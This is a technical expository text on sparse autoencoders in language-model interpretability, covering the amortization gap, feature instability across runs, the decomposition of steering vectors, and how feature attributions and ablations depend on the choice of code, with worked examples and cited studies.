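Most of the computation for finding codes happens once, while the encoder is trained, instead of in a new search for every vector. Statisticians call this amortized inference. The amortization gap is the difference between the best codes an encoder can produce and the best codes a search can find.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a one-pass encoder always has such a gap, even when a search could recover every code. They assume that each vector is an exact sum of at most K atoms, with K at least 2, and that the dictionary satisfies the restricted isometry property. Their proof compares the ranks of two matrices, but a shorter argument gives the same result. Suppose an encoder recovers every code exactly. When atom i is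 active with any other atom j, the detector for i must return the coefficient of i whatever the coefficient of j is, so it must give zero for atom j. But with more atoms than dimensions, at least one atom is a weighted sum of the others. Its detector gives zero for each of the others, so it also gives zero for the atom it should detect.

This is a worst-case result, as O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge. It shows that an encoder gets some codes wrong, but not how many or by how much. An encoder could still approximately recover most of the typical codes, or choose the right atoms and get only their coefficients wrong, as in the example above. The theorem doesn't cover encoders that refine their code over several steps.

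Their experiments give some idea of the size of the gap. They built artificial vectors of 8 numbers, each combining 3 of 16 known atoms, and gave each method the true dictionary. An encoder with a hidden layer produced codes whose correlation with the true ones was nearly 10% higher than the ordinary encoder's. A search that started from the ordinary encoder's output did best. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding, which searches for each code throughout training, beat the others by more than 10%.

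The comparison on GPT-2 small is less clear. O'Neill and colleagues trained three models with 16,896 atoms each on activation vectors from 406 million tokens. They scored interpretability by asking GPT-4o to explain an atom and then use the explanation to predict which texts activate it.

| Method | Active atoms | Normalized squared error | Median interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass encoder | 35.7 | 0.061 | about 0.6 |
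| Encoder with a hidden layer | 31.1 | 0.055 | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding | 18.6 | 0.070 | about 0.6 |

Sparse coding used about half as many atoms as the one-pass encoder (ignoring coefficients below 0.00001) but left more error, so we can't tell which would do better at equal sparsity. The methods also differ in more than the encoder, because each learned its own dictionary. The encoder with a hidden layer was sparser, more accurate and easier to interpret than the ordinary one. This is some evidence against Bricken and colleagues' worry that a stronger method would find unnatural features, although an atom can be easy to label without being something the network uses.

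*Beyond SAEs* isolates the encoder by keeping a trained dictionary fixed and searching again for each vector's code. The vectors are artificial, so their true codes are known. Each vector has 768 numbers and about 60 active atoms.

| Autoencoder | Average cosine similarity of learned and true atoms | Correlation with true coefficients, encoder → search | Variance explained, encoder → search |
|---|---|---|---|
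| ReLU, 3,072 atoms | 0.98 | 0.83 → 0.98 | 66% → 89% |
| TopK, 3,072 atoms | 0.98 | 0.86 → 0.95 | 81% → 92% |
| ReLU, 12,288 atoms | 0.37 | 0.16 → 0.17 | 27% → 25% |
| TopK, 12,288 atoms | 0.18 | 0.02 → 0.02 | 40% → 42% |

The autoencoders with smaller dictionaries had learned nearly all the right atoms, and most of their remaining error came from the encoder. Those with larger dictionaries had learned the wrong atoms, and searching for better coefficients hardly helped. Searching after training therefore helps much only if the dictionary is already good, but searching throughout training can improve the dictionary itself. The same paper tested a method that does this, and it recovered both the atoms and the coefficients almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings, including those with 12,288 atoms.

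### Shrinkage, and what TopK gives up to avoid it

An autoencoder with an l1 penalty would return inexact codes even if its encoder were perfect, because the penalty shrinks the coefficients. For a single atom with a true coefficient of 2 and a penalty of λ = 1, the loss (2 − z)² + z is smallest at z = 1.5. The loss is 1.75 there and 2 at the true coefficient, z = 2. When several perpendicular atoms are active, each coefficient shrinks by the same amount, so small ones lose a larger share. Coefficients of 2 and 1 become 1.5 and 0.5, and their ratio changes from 2 to 3.

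One remedy is to keep the atoms that the penalized search selects and refit their coefficients without the penalty. *Beyond SAEs* does this before each update of the dictionary. On Pythia-160M with refitting, every atom was in use and the codes explained 92% of the variance. Without refitting, it took twice the penalty to reach a similar number of active atoms per code, 9,767 of the 12,288 atoms never activated, and the codes explained 69% of the variance.

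TopK avoids shrinkage by dropping the penalty. Its loss for the single atom is (2 − z)², which is smallest at z = 2. But without a penalty, every exact code that uses at most k atoms has zero loss. For x = (1, 1) and k = 2, these include (0, 0, √2) and (1, 1, 0). An l1 penalty would add 1.41λ to the loss of the first and 2λ to the loss of the second.

### One direction, many sets of atoms

Delisle and Tan show that this ambiguity affects real autoencoders, especially the atoms that seem to matter most. In the middle layers of many language models, a few activation values are enormous, often on the first token of a text. These values help create attention sinks, tokens that attract attention from later tokens. They also produce the dominant direction, v, which accounts for most of the variance.

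Suppose that x equals av, with a positive. Choose any direction u perpendicular to v and any angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees. Two atoms can then lean away from v on opposite sides:

cos θ · v + sin θ · u and cos θ · v − sin θ · u

If each atom in the pair has coefficient a/(2 cos θ), the sideways parts cancel and the sum is exactly av. We can choose θ and u freely, so infinitely many pairs work, and two pairs with different u can be almost perpendicular. All of them have zero loss under TopK if k is at least 2, but their l1 norm depends on θ. It is a/cos θ, which is 1.41a at 45 degrees (the angle of d1 and d2 from d3) and 5.76a at 80 degrees, compared with a for a single atom along v.

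These pairs also distort ablation, the standard test in which researchers set an atom's coefficient to zero and measure the damage. Removing both atoms leaves a squared error of a². Removing one leaves a²/(4 cos² θ), because nothing cancels the sideways part of the remaining atom. When θ exceeds 60 degrees, removing one atom leaves a larger squared error than removing both, and at 80 degrees the error is about eight times as large. An atom can therefore look very important only because another atom cancels most of its contribution.

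Delisle and Tan ranked atoms by how much ablating each one raised the language model's prediction loss. They counted an atom as shared if another training run had an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The top-ranked atoms were shared less often than randomly chosen ones. In five models, 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match on average, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random atoms.

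Removing only the sideways part of each top-50 atom, which leaves the reconstruction along v intact, tests whether cancellation was responsible. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole atom. The result was different in Qwen when atoms were removed together. For a group of 141 atoms aligned with v, removing the parts along v added 6.11 units of loss, while removing the sideways parts added only 0.66, as we would expect if the sideways parts cancel within the group. In GPT-2, removing the sideways parts of a group of 455 atoms still did more damage than removing the parts along v (1.32 against 0.83), so cancelling pairs explain that model's results less completely.

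If TopK's indifference to coefficient size causes the instability, an l1 penalty should reduce it. Delisle and Tan trained five GPT-2 autoencoders at each of four penalty strengths:

| l1 penalty added to TopK | Top-50 atoms shared | All active atoms shared | Average active atoms per token | Variance outside v left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 45.8% | 64.0 | 13.9% |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 47.9% | 64.0 | 13.9% |
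| 0.1 | 52.1% | 51.2% | 63.8 | 13.9% |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 57.3% | 63.5 | 13.9% |

With the penalty, the number of atoms partly aligned with v rose from 65 to about 1,300, and such atoms still made up 73% of the top 50, so the penalty didn't simply replace them with one atom along v. But different runs now learned similar partly aligned atoms. The penalty seems to have made the components perpendicular to v reproducible as well, which the two-atom construction doesn't explain, since it leaves u unconstrained at any penalty.

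The result also depends on the training setup. In a separate ten-run experiment that also limited gradient size at each training step, the same penalty of 0.3 left a median of 0.05 active atoms per token, so the autoencoder had effectively stopped working.

Other experiments support the main explanation. When Delisle and Tan started one atom along v and trained with ordinary TopK, top-50 sharing in GPT-2 rose from 5.5% to 68%, although the error increased. When they removed v from the vectors before training and added it back afterwards, sharing in the affected models rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Leaving the first token of each text out of the importance ranking, without any retraining, raised sharing in GPT-2 from 5.5% to 70%, so much of the instability comes from that one token position.

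The table compares five designs by the share of their top 50 atoms that recur in another run. BatchTopK limits the total number of active atoms across a batch of tokens, so the number can vary from token to token. A gated autoencoder selects the active atoms separately from setting the size of their coefficients.

| Model | Variance along v | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
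| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 33% | 32% | 47% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 11% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56% | 62% | 61% | 99% | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10% | 14% | 12% | 86% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90% | 90% | 75% | 63% | 95% |

The gated design is a useful test because its usual penalty affects the choice of atoms but not the parameters that only set coefficient size. Adding an l1 penalty on the coefficients raised sharing in GPT-2 from 11% to as much as 98%. With a weaker penalty, sharing was 89% when the penalty updated only the size parameters and 10% when it updated only the shared encoder. This is good evidence that the penalty raises sharing by restricting coefficient size, not just by making codes sparser.

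These results concern which dictionary training produces, not how many codes a given dictionary allows. Even with the strongest penalty, 43% of GPT-2's active atoms had no match.

### Non-unique codes and non-unique dictionaries

With a fixed dictionary, an activation vector can have more than one code. For example, (2, 1) equals both 2d1 + d2 and d1 + √2d3. The dictionary itself may also not be unique for a fixed set of activation vectors, so two training runs can learn different atoms. Either problem can occur without the other. Two dictionaries can each determine every code uniquely and still have no atom in common, and two runs could learn the same dictionary but have encoders that return different codes. Nelson and colleagues' impossibility theorem concerns the latter case.

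Most of the evidence concerns dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the atoms of two runs one to one, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction. An atom counted as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 atoms, two runs shared 30% of their atoms. On Pythia-160M, with about 33,000, they shared 42%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's atoms appeared in none of the other eight.

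Some unmatched atoms are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted its activity with 86.5% accuracy. Its closest match in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Each run therefore misses some interpretable features that another run finds. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

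Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They report an agreement of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M and argue that researchers should treat consistency as a standard measure of quality. The 0.80 is the average cosine similarity of matched atoms, not the share of atoms that match. If 60% of atoms had identical partners and the rest had partners with a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% would pass a threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues also used half as many atoms as Paulo and Belrose did on the same model, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries agree more. In addition, Song and colleagues took activations from a different place in the network and chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. The two results are therefore more compatible than they appear from a direct comparison of 30% and 0.80.

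The studies disagree about which design is most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK among the best and ReLU with an l1 penalty worse, while Paulo and Belrose, like Delisle and Tan, found ReLU with l1 more stable. Differences in how they treat rare atoms may explain part of the disagreement. In Song and colleagues' data, the average similarity between runs was only 0.51 for the group of atoms that activate least often, compared with 0.96 for the most common group, and the ReLU autoencoder had more rare atoms. Delisle and Tan leave out atoms that activate on fewer than about one token in a thousand.

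Two runs can disagree without either being wrong. Song and colleagues generated vectors from 80 true features and trained autoencoders with 160 atoms on them. The learned dictionaries matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95 but matched each other with only 0.77, because several learned atoms could represent the same feature equally well. According to Delisle and Tan, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that in real models, individual atoms often don't recur across runs but the subspaces they span largely do. Two runs might then agree on a plane but use different pairs of atoms within it, so an analyst who reads the atoms one at a time would get two different descriptions.

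Better codes during training can make dictionaries more consistent. In *Beyond SAEs*, the method that searches throughout training also refits the coefficients and penalizes similar atoms that are active together. Across four small vision and language models, matched atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, and their coefficients had a correlation of 0.78. These figures are 18% and 36% higher than the average of six other designs, but only 2% and 13% higher than the best of the six on each measure. The paper doesn't test models with billions of parameters.

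### Description length as a selection rule

We could also choose the description that takes the fewest bits to write down, rather than the one with the fewest atoms or the smallest sum of coefficients. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) treats an autoencoder as a way to send activation vectors to a receiver, who rebuilds them from the transmitted codes and decoder. Among autoencoders whose error stays below a chosen tolerance, we choose the one with the shortest message. The error can be either the reconstruction error or the change in the language model's prediction loss. This criterion is motivated by statistics, where models with shorter descriptions often generalize better to new data.

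We can roughly compare the codes discussed so far under this rule by assuming 8 bits per number and a dictionary of 24,576 atoms for vectors of 768 numbers. A sparse code must specify which atoms are active and their coefficients.

| Message | Approximate bits |
|---|---|
| The vector itself | 6,100 |
| Code with 50 active atoms | 900 |
| Minimum-l1 solution, 768 active atoms | 11,100 |
| Minimum-l2 solution, 24,576 active atoms | 197,000 |

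Both exact solutions take more bits than the vector they describe. The 50-atom code is much shorter, but it is only approximate, and a coarser version of the vector would be shorter too. The dictionary takes about 151 million bits, but the sender transmits it only once. The 50-atom code saves about 5,200 bits per vector, so the total savings equal the size of the dictionary after about 29,000 vectors.

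Description length can also break ties that the l0 norm can't. An efficient scheme gives shorter labels to more common atoms, roughly 3 bits for an atom active on one token in 8 and 10 bits for one active on one token in 1,000. For x = (2, 1), the choice between d1 with d2 and d1 with d3 would then depend partly on whether d2 or d3 is more common in the data. This is the kind of tie-breaker requested in the 2024 post on incoherent explanations.

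The rule still depends on choices that the activation vector doesn't determine, including the tolerance, the precision of the coefficients and the labeling scheme. Two identical atoms that are equally common remain tied. The bigger assumption is that a short description identifies the features the network uses. Good generalization is a reason to expect a description to work on new activation vectors, but a weaker reason to think the network computes with the same parts, because nobody trained the network to be easy to compress with our dictionary.

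### Steering vectors

Researchers also use trained dictionaries to interpret steering vectors, which they add to a model's activation vectors to change its behavior. They often make a steering vector by running the model on pairs of prompts, one with the desired behavior and one without, and averaging the differences between the pairs' activation vectors. The result has the same number of coordinates as an activation vector, but the encoder was not trained on vectors like it.

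Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B with the Gemma Scope dictionaries. Their main steering vector was for corrigibility, meaning a willingness to accept correction. The encoder's strongest feature for this vector was number 4888, with a coefficient of 95.0. For a vector of zeros, feature 4888 was again the strongest, with a coefficient of 89.1, and four of the top five features were the same. The steering vector is so short compared with ordinary activation vectors that the code mostly reflects the encoder's offsets.

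Making the steering vector longer doesn't solve the problem. Ordinary activation vectors have a large negative component along feature 4888 whatever the prompt, and the encoder's offset of +86.2 compensates for it. Subtracting one prompt's activations from another's removes this shared component, and scaling the result can't restore it.

The second problem is that a difference between two nonnegative codes usually has negative coefficients. Of the features that were active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the desired behavior. Their coefficients in the steering vector should be negative, but the encoder returns zero for them and may activate another feature in their place. Feature 14004 was active mainly on the prompts without the behavior, and its direction has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with that of feature 3517. The encoder therefore gave feature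 3517 a positive coefficient, though that feature was rarely active on either kind of prompt. Even the best positive multiple of feature 3517 leaves about a third of the squared length of a negative 14004 term unexplained.

A search with the same dictionary avoids the encoder's offsets, but it must still choose between a negative amount of one feature and a positive amount of a nearly opposite one. Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the activation vectors for both prompts and then subtracting the codes. This gives the encoder inputs like those it was trained on and allows negative coefficients, but it combines the errors of two decompositions. They left testing this method to future work.

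Subtracting two prompts' codes can give a different result from decomposing the difference between their activations, even when every code is exact. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the activation is (1, 1) on the prompt with the behavior and (0, 1) on the other. Their minimum-l1 codes are (0, 0, √2) and (0, 1, 0), so subtracting gives (0, −1, √2), which means more of d3 and less of d2. The steering vector is (1, 0), and its minimum-l1 code is (1, 0, 0), which uses only d1, an atom that was active on neither prompt.

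## How feature attributions change with the decomposition

Researchers usually want to know both which atoms are active and which ones contribute to a network behavior, such as predicting "are" rather than "is" after a plural subject. A feature attribution is a score for how much one feature's coefficient contributes to a chosen output. The score depends on the code, so the same behavior can be attributed to different features under two exact codes for the same vector.

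### Gradient attribution

Let F be a single number computed from the network's output, such as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The gradient g is a list of n numbers that gives the rate at which F changes with each coordinate of x. Raising the coefficient zᵢ moves x along dᵢ, so by the chain rule F changes at the rate g·dᵢ. Gradient attribution multiplies this rate by the coefficient:

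sᵢ = zᵢ(g·dᵢ)

The score estimates how much F would fall if we set zᵢ to zero. One backward pass gives g, from which we can compute the scores of all the features at that layer and token. Deleting the features one at a time would take a separate run for each.

The gradient often gives a good estimate of the effect of deleting a feature. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested it on four pairs of language models and autoencoders. Among deletions that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases. A regression of the output on the feature's coefficient got the direction right in only 17% to 35%. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Deleting the feature ranked first by a statistical measure of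 association hardly changed this probability, while deleting the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The gradient predicted both results.

### The total is fixed, but its division is not

For any exact code, the scores add up to the same number:

Σ zᵢ(g·dᵢ) = g·(Σ zᵢdᵢ) = g·Dz = g·x

The total score, g·x, depends only on the network and the input, because both the gradient g and the activation x do. How the total is divided among features also depends on the code. Switching from z to another exact code, z + v, changes the score of feature i by vᵢ(g·dᵢ), and these changes add up to g·Dv = 0.

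In the two-dimensional example, suppose the output depends only on the first coordinate of x, with g = (1, 0). The rates g·dᵢ are 1 for d1, 0 for d2 and 0.707 for d3. The table gives the scores for four exact codes of x = (1, 1).

| Code | Score of d1 | Score of d2 | Score of d3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-l1, (0, 0, 1.414) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum-l2, (0.5, 0.5, 0.707) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
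| d1 and d2 only, (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| With a negative coefficient, (2, 2, −1.414) | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

All four codes represent the same activation vector and produce the same output. The exact codes (t, t, √2(1 − t)) have scores (t, 0, 1 − t), so d1 can get anywhere from none to all of the credit, even when the coefficients are nonnegative.

Some conclusions don't depend on the code. The score of d2 is always zero because moving the activation along d2 doesn't change the output. The score of d3 is zero in the third row only because its coefficient is zero in that code. Whether a feature raises or lowers the output is also the same across nonnegative codes that give it a nonzero score, since the score has the sign of g·dᵢ.

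With more atoms, two codes for the same activation vector can attribute an output to entirely different features. In the five-atom example, suppose the output is the second coordinate. Under the sparsest code, a1 and a2 score 0.5 each and the other three atoms score zero. Under the minimum-l1 code, a1 and a2 score zero and the other three score 1/3 each.

### Deleting a feature

Ablation, the other common method, measures an actual change in the output, but the intervention itself depends on the code, because deleting feature i subtracts zᵢdᵢ from x. Deleting d3 from x = (1, 1) leaves (0, 0) under the minimum-l1 code and (0.5, 0.5) under the minimum-l2 code. Under the code (1, 1, 0), it changes nothing. These are three different experiments, so different results wouldn't contradict one another.

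Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether deleting matched features from different training runs' autoencoders has the same effect on an image model's output. Li deleted a feature from one run, separately deleted its closest match from another, and compared the two changes in output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, 12% to 70% of matched pairs passed. In a separate check, Li kept every atom's direction but gave it another atom's encoder weights, and no pair passed, which shows that having the same direction is not enough for two deletions to have the same effect.

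A formula from the same paper shows what else has to match. The squared difference between the two subtracted contributions, relative to the squared size of the first, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the two features' coefficients across tokens, and r is the size of the second feature's coefficients divided by the size of the first's. For d3 in the two exact codes of (1, 1), c and ρ are both 1. Replacing the minimum-l1 deletion with the minimum-l2 one gives r = 1/2 and a difference of 0.25, which just passes. The reverse replacement gives r = 2 and a difference of 1, which fails.

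### Why single deletions need not add up

If F is linear in x, deleting feature i lowers F by exactly sᵢ, and the effects of single deletions add up to the total. This holds even when features cancel, but the individual effects can then be much larger than the total. With the extra atom d4 = (−1, 0), the vector (1, 0) has the exact code (11, 0, 0, 10). If F is the first coordinate of x, d1 scores 11 and d4 scores −10, while the total is 1.

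Deleting one of two cancelling features can move x far from its original value. Because real networks aren't linear, the gradient poorly predicts the effect of such a large change. Delisle and Tan's most damaging deletions seem to have worked largely by breaking such cancellations.

Nonlinearity can prevent the effects of deleting single features from summing to the total effect, even when nothing cancels. For example, the product x₁x₂ and the capped sum min(x₁ + x₂, 1) both equal 1 at x = (1, 1) and 0 at the zero vector. The product is 0 unless both coordinates are nonzero, while the capped sum reaches 1 when either coordinate is 1 and the other is 0. The table shows how much each output falls when we delete one feature.

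| Code | Product: delete d1, d2 or d3 | Capped sum: delete d1, d2 or d3 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-l1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Minimum-l2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 | 0, 0, 0 |
| d1 and d2 only | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Deleting all the features at once lowers either output by 1. Depending on the code, the effects of deleting each feature alone add up to 1, 1.75 or 2 for the product, and to 1 or 0 for the capped sum. A search for important features often keeps only those whose deletion changes the output by more than a threshold, a procedure that *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes. For the capped sum, this procedure would keep d3 under the minimum-l1 code and nothing under the other two.

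### What integrated gradients repair

Gradient attribution also works poorly for both outputs. At (1, 1), the gradient of the product is (1, 1), so the scores add up to 2, but the output is 1. The capped sum is flat there, so every score is zero.

Integrated gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, address this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input. If the baseline is the zero code, the line consists of the codes αz, with α running from 0 to 1. These decode to αx, which is the same line in activation space for every exact code. The averaged gradient ḡ is therefore the same too, and the score becomes

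zᵢ(ḡ·dᵢ)

These scores add up to ḡ·x, which equals F(x) − F(0), so their total now matches the change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. A feature also no longer scores zero just because the output has leveled off.

The division among features still depends on the code. For both the product and the capped sum, ḡ is (0.5, 0.5). The scores are (0, 0, 1) for the minimum-l1 code, (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) for the minimum-l2 code and (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the code that uses only d1 and d2. Sundararajan and colleagues justify their method with axioms for dividing credit for a given function and input. Two codes are different inputs to the function that decodes z and computes F, so the axioms don't require their scores to agree.

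Integrated gradients also don't predict what happens when we delete a feature. Under the code (1, 1, 0), d1 gets an attribution of 0.5 for both outputs, but deleting it reduces the product to zero and leaves the capped sum unchanged. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves more generally that methods with completeness and a linearity property can give misleading results about how even a very simple model would behave on changed inputs.

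Attributions also depend on the baseline. *SCALAR* (2025) uses the zero code, whereas *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) often compares two prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Each feature's score then depends on the difference between its coefficients in the two prompts' codes. Suppose the two activation vectors are (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the output is again the first coordinate. With minimum-l1 codes for both, d3 receives the whole output difference of 1. With the codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0), d1 receives it instead.

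### Where the reconstruction error goes

A trained autoencoder leaves an error, e = x − Dz, which the total has to include:

g·x = Σ zᵢ(g·dᵢ) + g·e

For x = (2, 1), the encoder in the two-dimensional example returned the code (1, 0, 2.12), which decodes to (2.5, 1.5) and leaves an error of (−0.5, −0.5). With g = (1, 0), d1 scores 1, d3 scores 1.5 and the error scores −0.5, for a total of 2. The minimum-l1 code has no error, and d1 and d3 score 1 each. So the features' scores can add up to different amounts when codes have different errors, here 2.5 for the encoder's code and 2 for the minimum-l1 code.

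Marks and colleagues treat the error as an extra component of the network, with its own score. They built sparse feature circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M by keeping the features and errors with the largest estimated effects. Fewer than 100 of these components accounted for most of the model's performance on the task, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But each error is a whole vector with no label, so one error can have the combined effect of many features. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model, even though the autoencoders left only 1% to 15% of the variance unexplained. Removing errors elsewhere in the network did less damage.

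Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of x can predict about half of the reconstruction error vector. When they replaced activations with reconstructions plus one part of the error at a time, the predictable and unpredictable parts each affected the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size.

Attribution graphs, which trace how features at one layer affect features at later layers and the output, have the same error term. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build these graphs with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of a layer's neurons from its input. They hold attention patterns and some scaling factors fixed so that each feature's input is an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, input tokens and errors. The graph doesn't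 explain what caused the errors. For one prompt, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the input tokens with one type of transcoder and 37% with another. The rest came from errors. On a disguised request for malware, almost everything active on the disguised words was an error, so the graph couldn't show why the model refused.

Attribution methods normally hold the error fixed while a feature changes. If we instead recomputed the error as x − Dz after changing a coefficient, it would exactly cancel the change, and gradient attribution would give every feature a score of zero. Marks and colleagues therefore block the gradient from passing through the error. Holding the error fixed is reasonable at the layer where we intervene, but an intervention also changes the errors at later layers. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that a model rebuilt from transcoders and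 error terms matches the original only on the given input, because the errors are specific to that input.

In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) found that deleting one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases across five public pairs of TopK autoencoders. The features that switched on or off accounted for most of the change in the coefficients, but a standard attribution graph omits those that switch on. On one Pythia-70M pair, the standard graph's median error was 74% of the size of the true change. Li's version, which reselects the k largest values after the predicted change, reduced this to 12%.

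Li then wrote the predicted coefficients into the model while keeping the old reconstruction error. On subject-verb agreement, the improved coefficients predicted the change in the output less accurately than the standard ones, with an average prediction error of 0.285 versus 0.146. Predicting no change would have given 0.237. The features that switched on or off changed the reconstruction by 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the activation vector itself changed, and a change in the reconstruction error cancelled the excess. The output test covers only one task and one pair of autoencoders, but it shows that a large change in the coefficients can partly reflect a new description of nearly the same vector.

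### What can be compared across codes

The total g·x can be compared across codes if it includes the error's contribution. The rate g·dᵢ can also be compared for any atom that appears in both dictionaries.

The effect of adding a specified vector w to x, F(x + w) − F(x), is also comparable across codes, even when the network is nonlinear. Subtracting 0.5 of d3 is the same experiment under every code, whereas deleting d3 subtracts an amount that depends on the code. Researchers who report an ablation could therefore make it reproducible under another code by also reporting the vector they subtracted.

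The combined score of a group of atoms is sometimes comparable across codes. If two exact codes differ only within a group, the group's combined score is the same in both, because the total and the scores outside the group are the same. For example, two identical atoms have the same combined score however a coefficient is split between them. If the codes have different errors, this argument fails, but the group's score is still the same when all its atoms have the same g·dᵢ and their coefficients have the same sum in both codes. This could hold approximately for near-duplicates.

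A group's score is g·(Σ zᵢdᵢ), summed over the features in the group. Two groups that contribute the same vector therefore have the same score, even if they come from different dictionaries, and deleting either one has the same effect on the network. Ameisen and colleagues combine features with related meanings into "supernodes", but grouping by meaning doesn't guarantee that two groups contribute the same vector. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports recurring subspaces, which give some reason to hope that groups contributing the same vector exist.

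Li's attribution graphs also support comparing combinations of features instead of individual ones. Li trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M from different random starting points and tried to reconstruct one run's graph from another's. Matching features one to one recovered 22% of the graph, measured by squared size, while matching each feature to a weighted combination of the other run's features recovered 57%. For the part of the graph that involves only the first run's active features, combinations recovered 85%, but this fell to 47% when Li kept only the second run's active features. Restoring the tenth of the second run's inactive features closest to the activation cutoff reversed 73% of that drop.

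## Whether a sparse attribution is a mechanistic explanation

A feature attribution divides an output among the atoms of one code. A mechanistic explanation has to identify the variables that a network computes and describe how it uses them to produce the output. There is a simple argument that a sparse attribution doesn't do this:

1. Many codes reconstruct the same activation vector.
2. Sparsity is the analyst's rule for choosing among them.
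3. Nothing shows that the network uses this rule.

If all three premises are true, a sparse code doesn't by itself identify the parts of the mechanism.

The two-dimensional example shows that a sparse code can fail to match the mechanism that produced the activation vector. Suppose one component in an earlier layer adds d1 to the activation vector whenever the input has property A. Another component adds d2 whenever the input has property B, and later layers read only d1. When the input has both properties, x = (1, 1). The code that matches the mechanism is (1, 1, 0), because each coefficient is then the output of one component. The minimum-l1 solution instead uses only d3, and the minimum-l2 solution uses all three atoms.

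If we switch off the component that writes d1, the matching code loses only d1. In the minimum-l1 code, however, d2 also replaces d3, even though the component that writes d2 did the same thing before and after the switch-off.

In a different network, a single component might write 1.414 units of d3, and the minimum-l1 code would then be correct. The activation vector would still be (1, 1), so no calculation on that vector alone can distinguish the two networks.

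The codes all reconstruct the same x, but they imply different mechanisms, so they aren't equally good explanations. The code (2, 2, −1.414) would be correct only if the network wrote two units each of d1 and d2 and then subtracted some d3, and we could look for the components that do this. The argument shows that one kind of evidence can't settle which code is correct, but each of its premises allows for other kinds.

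### Fitting many activations at once

It is a theorem that many codes reconstruct a given vector when the dictionary is fixed and overcomplete. The dictionary itself is trained on millions or billions of vectors, and the same atoms have to work for all of them, which rules out most alternatives.

Suppose that the network in the example receives inputs with A alone, B alone or both, so the activation vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the dictionary can have only two atoms and coefficients can't be negative, d1 and d2 reconstruct the three vectors with four active atoms in total, and no other pair can do it with so few. Fitting all three vectors therefore recovers the variables that the network computes, which fitting (1, 1) alone could not do.

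This success depends on the size of the dictionary. Adding a third atom, d3, reduces the total number of active atoms from four to three and the total l1 norm from 4 to 3.41. Both totals are therefore lower with a separate atom for "A and B together", which no part of this network computes. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one atom for every training vector would reconstruct each vector exactly with a single active atom, without explaining anything about how the network works.

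In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether real dictionaries settle on a fixed set of units as they grow. They compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 atoms, by adding atoms from the larger dictionaries to the smaller ones. Some atoms, including one active on the phrase "make sure", reduced the smaller dictionary's error, so they carried information it had missed. Others increased the error because the smaller dictionary already represented the same information in another form.

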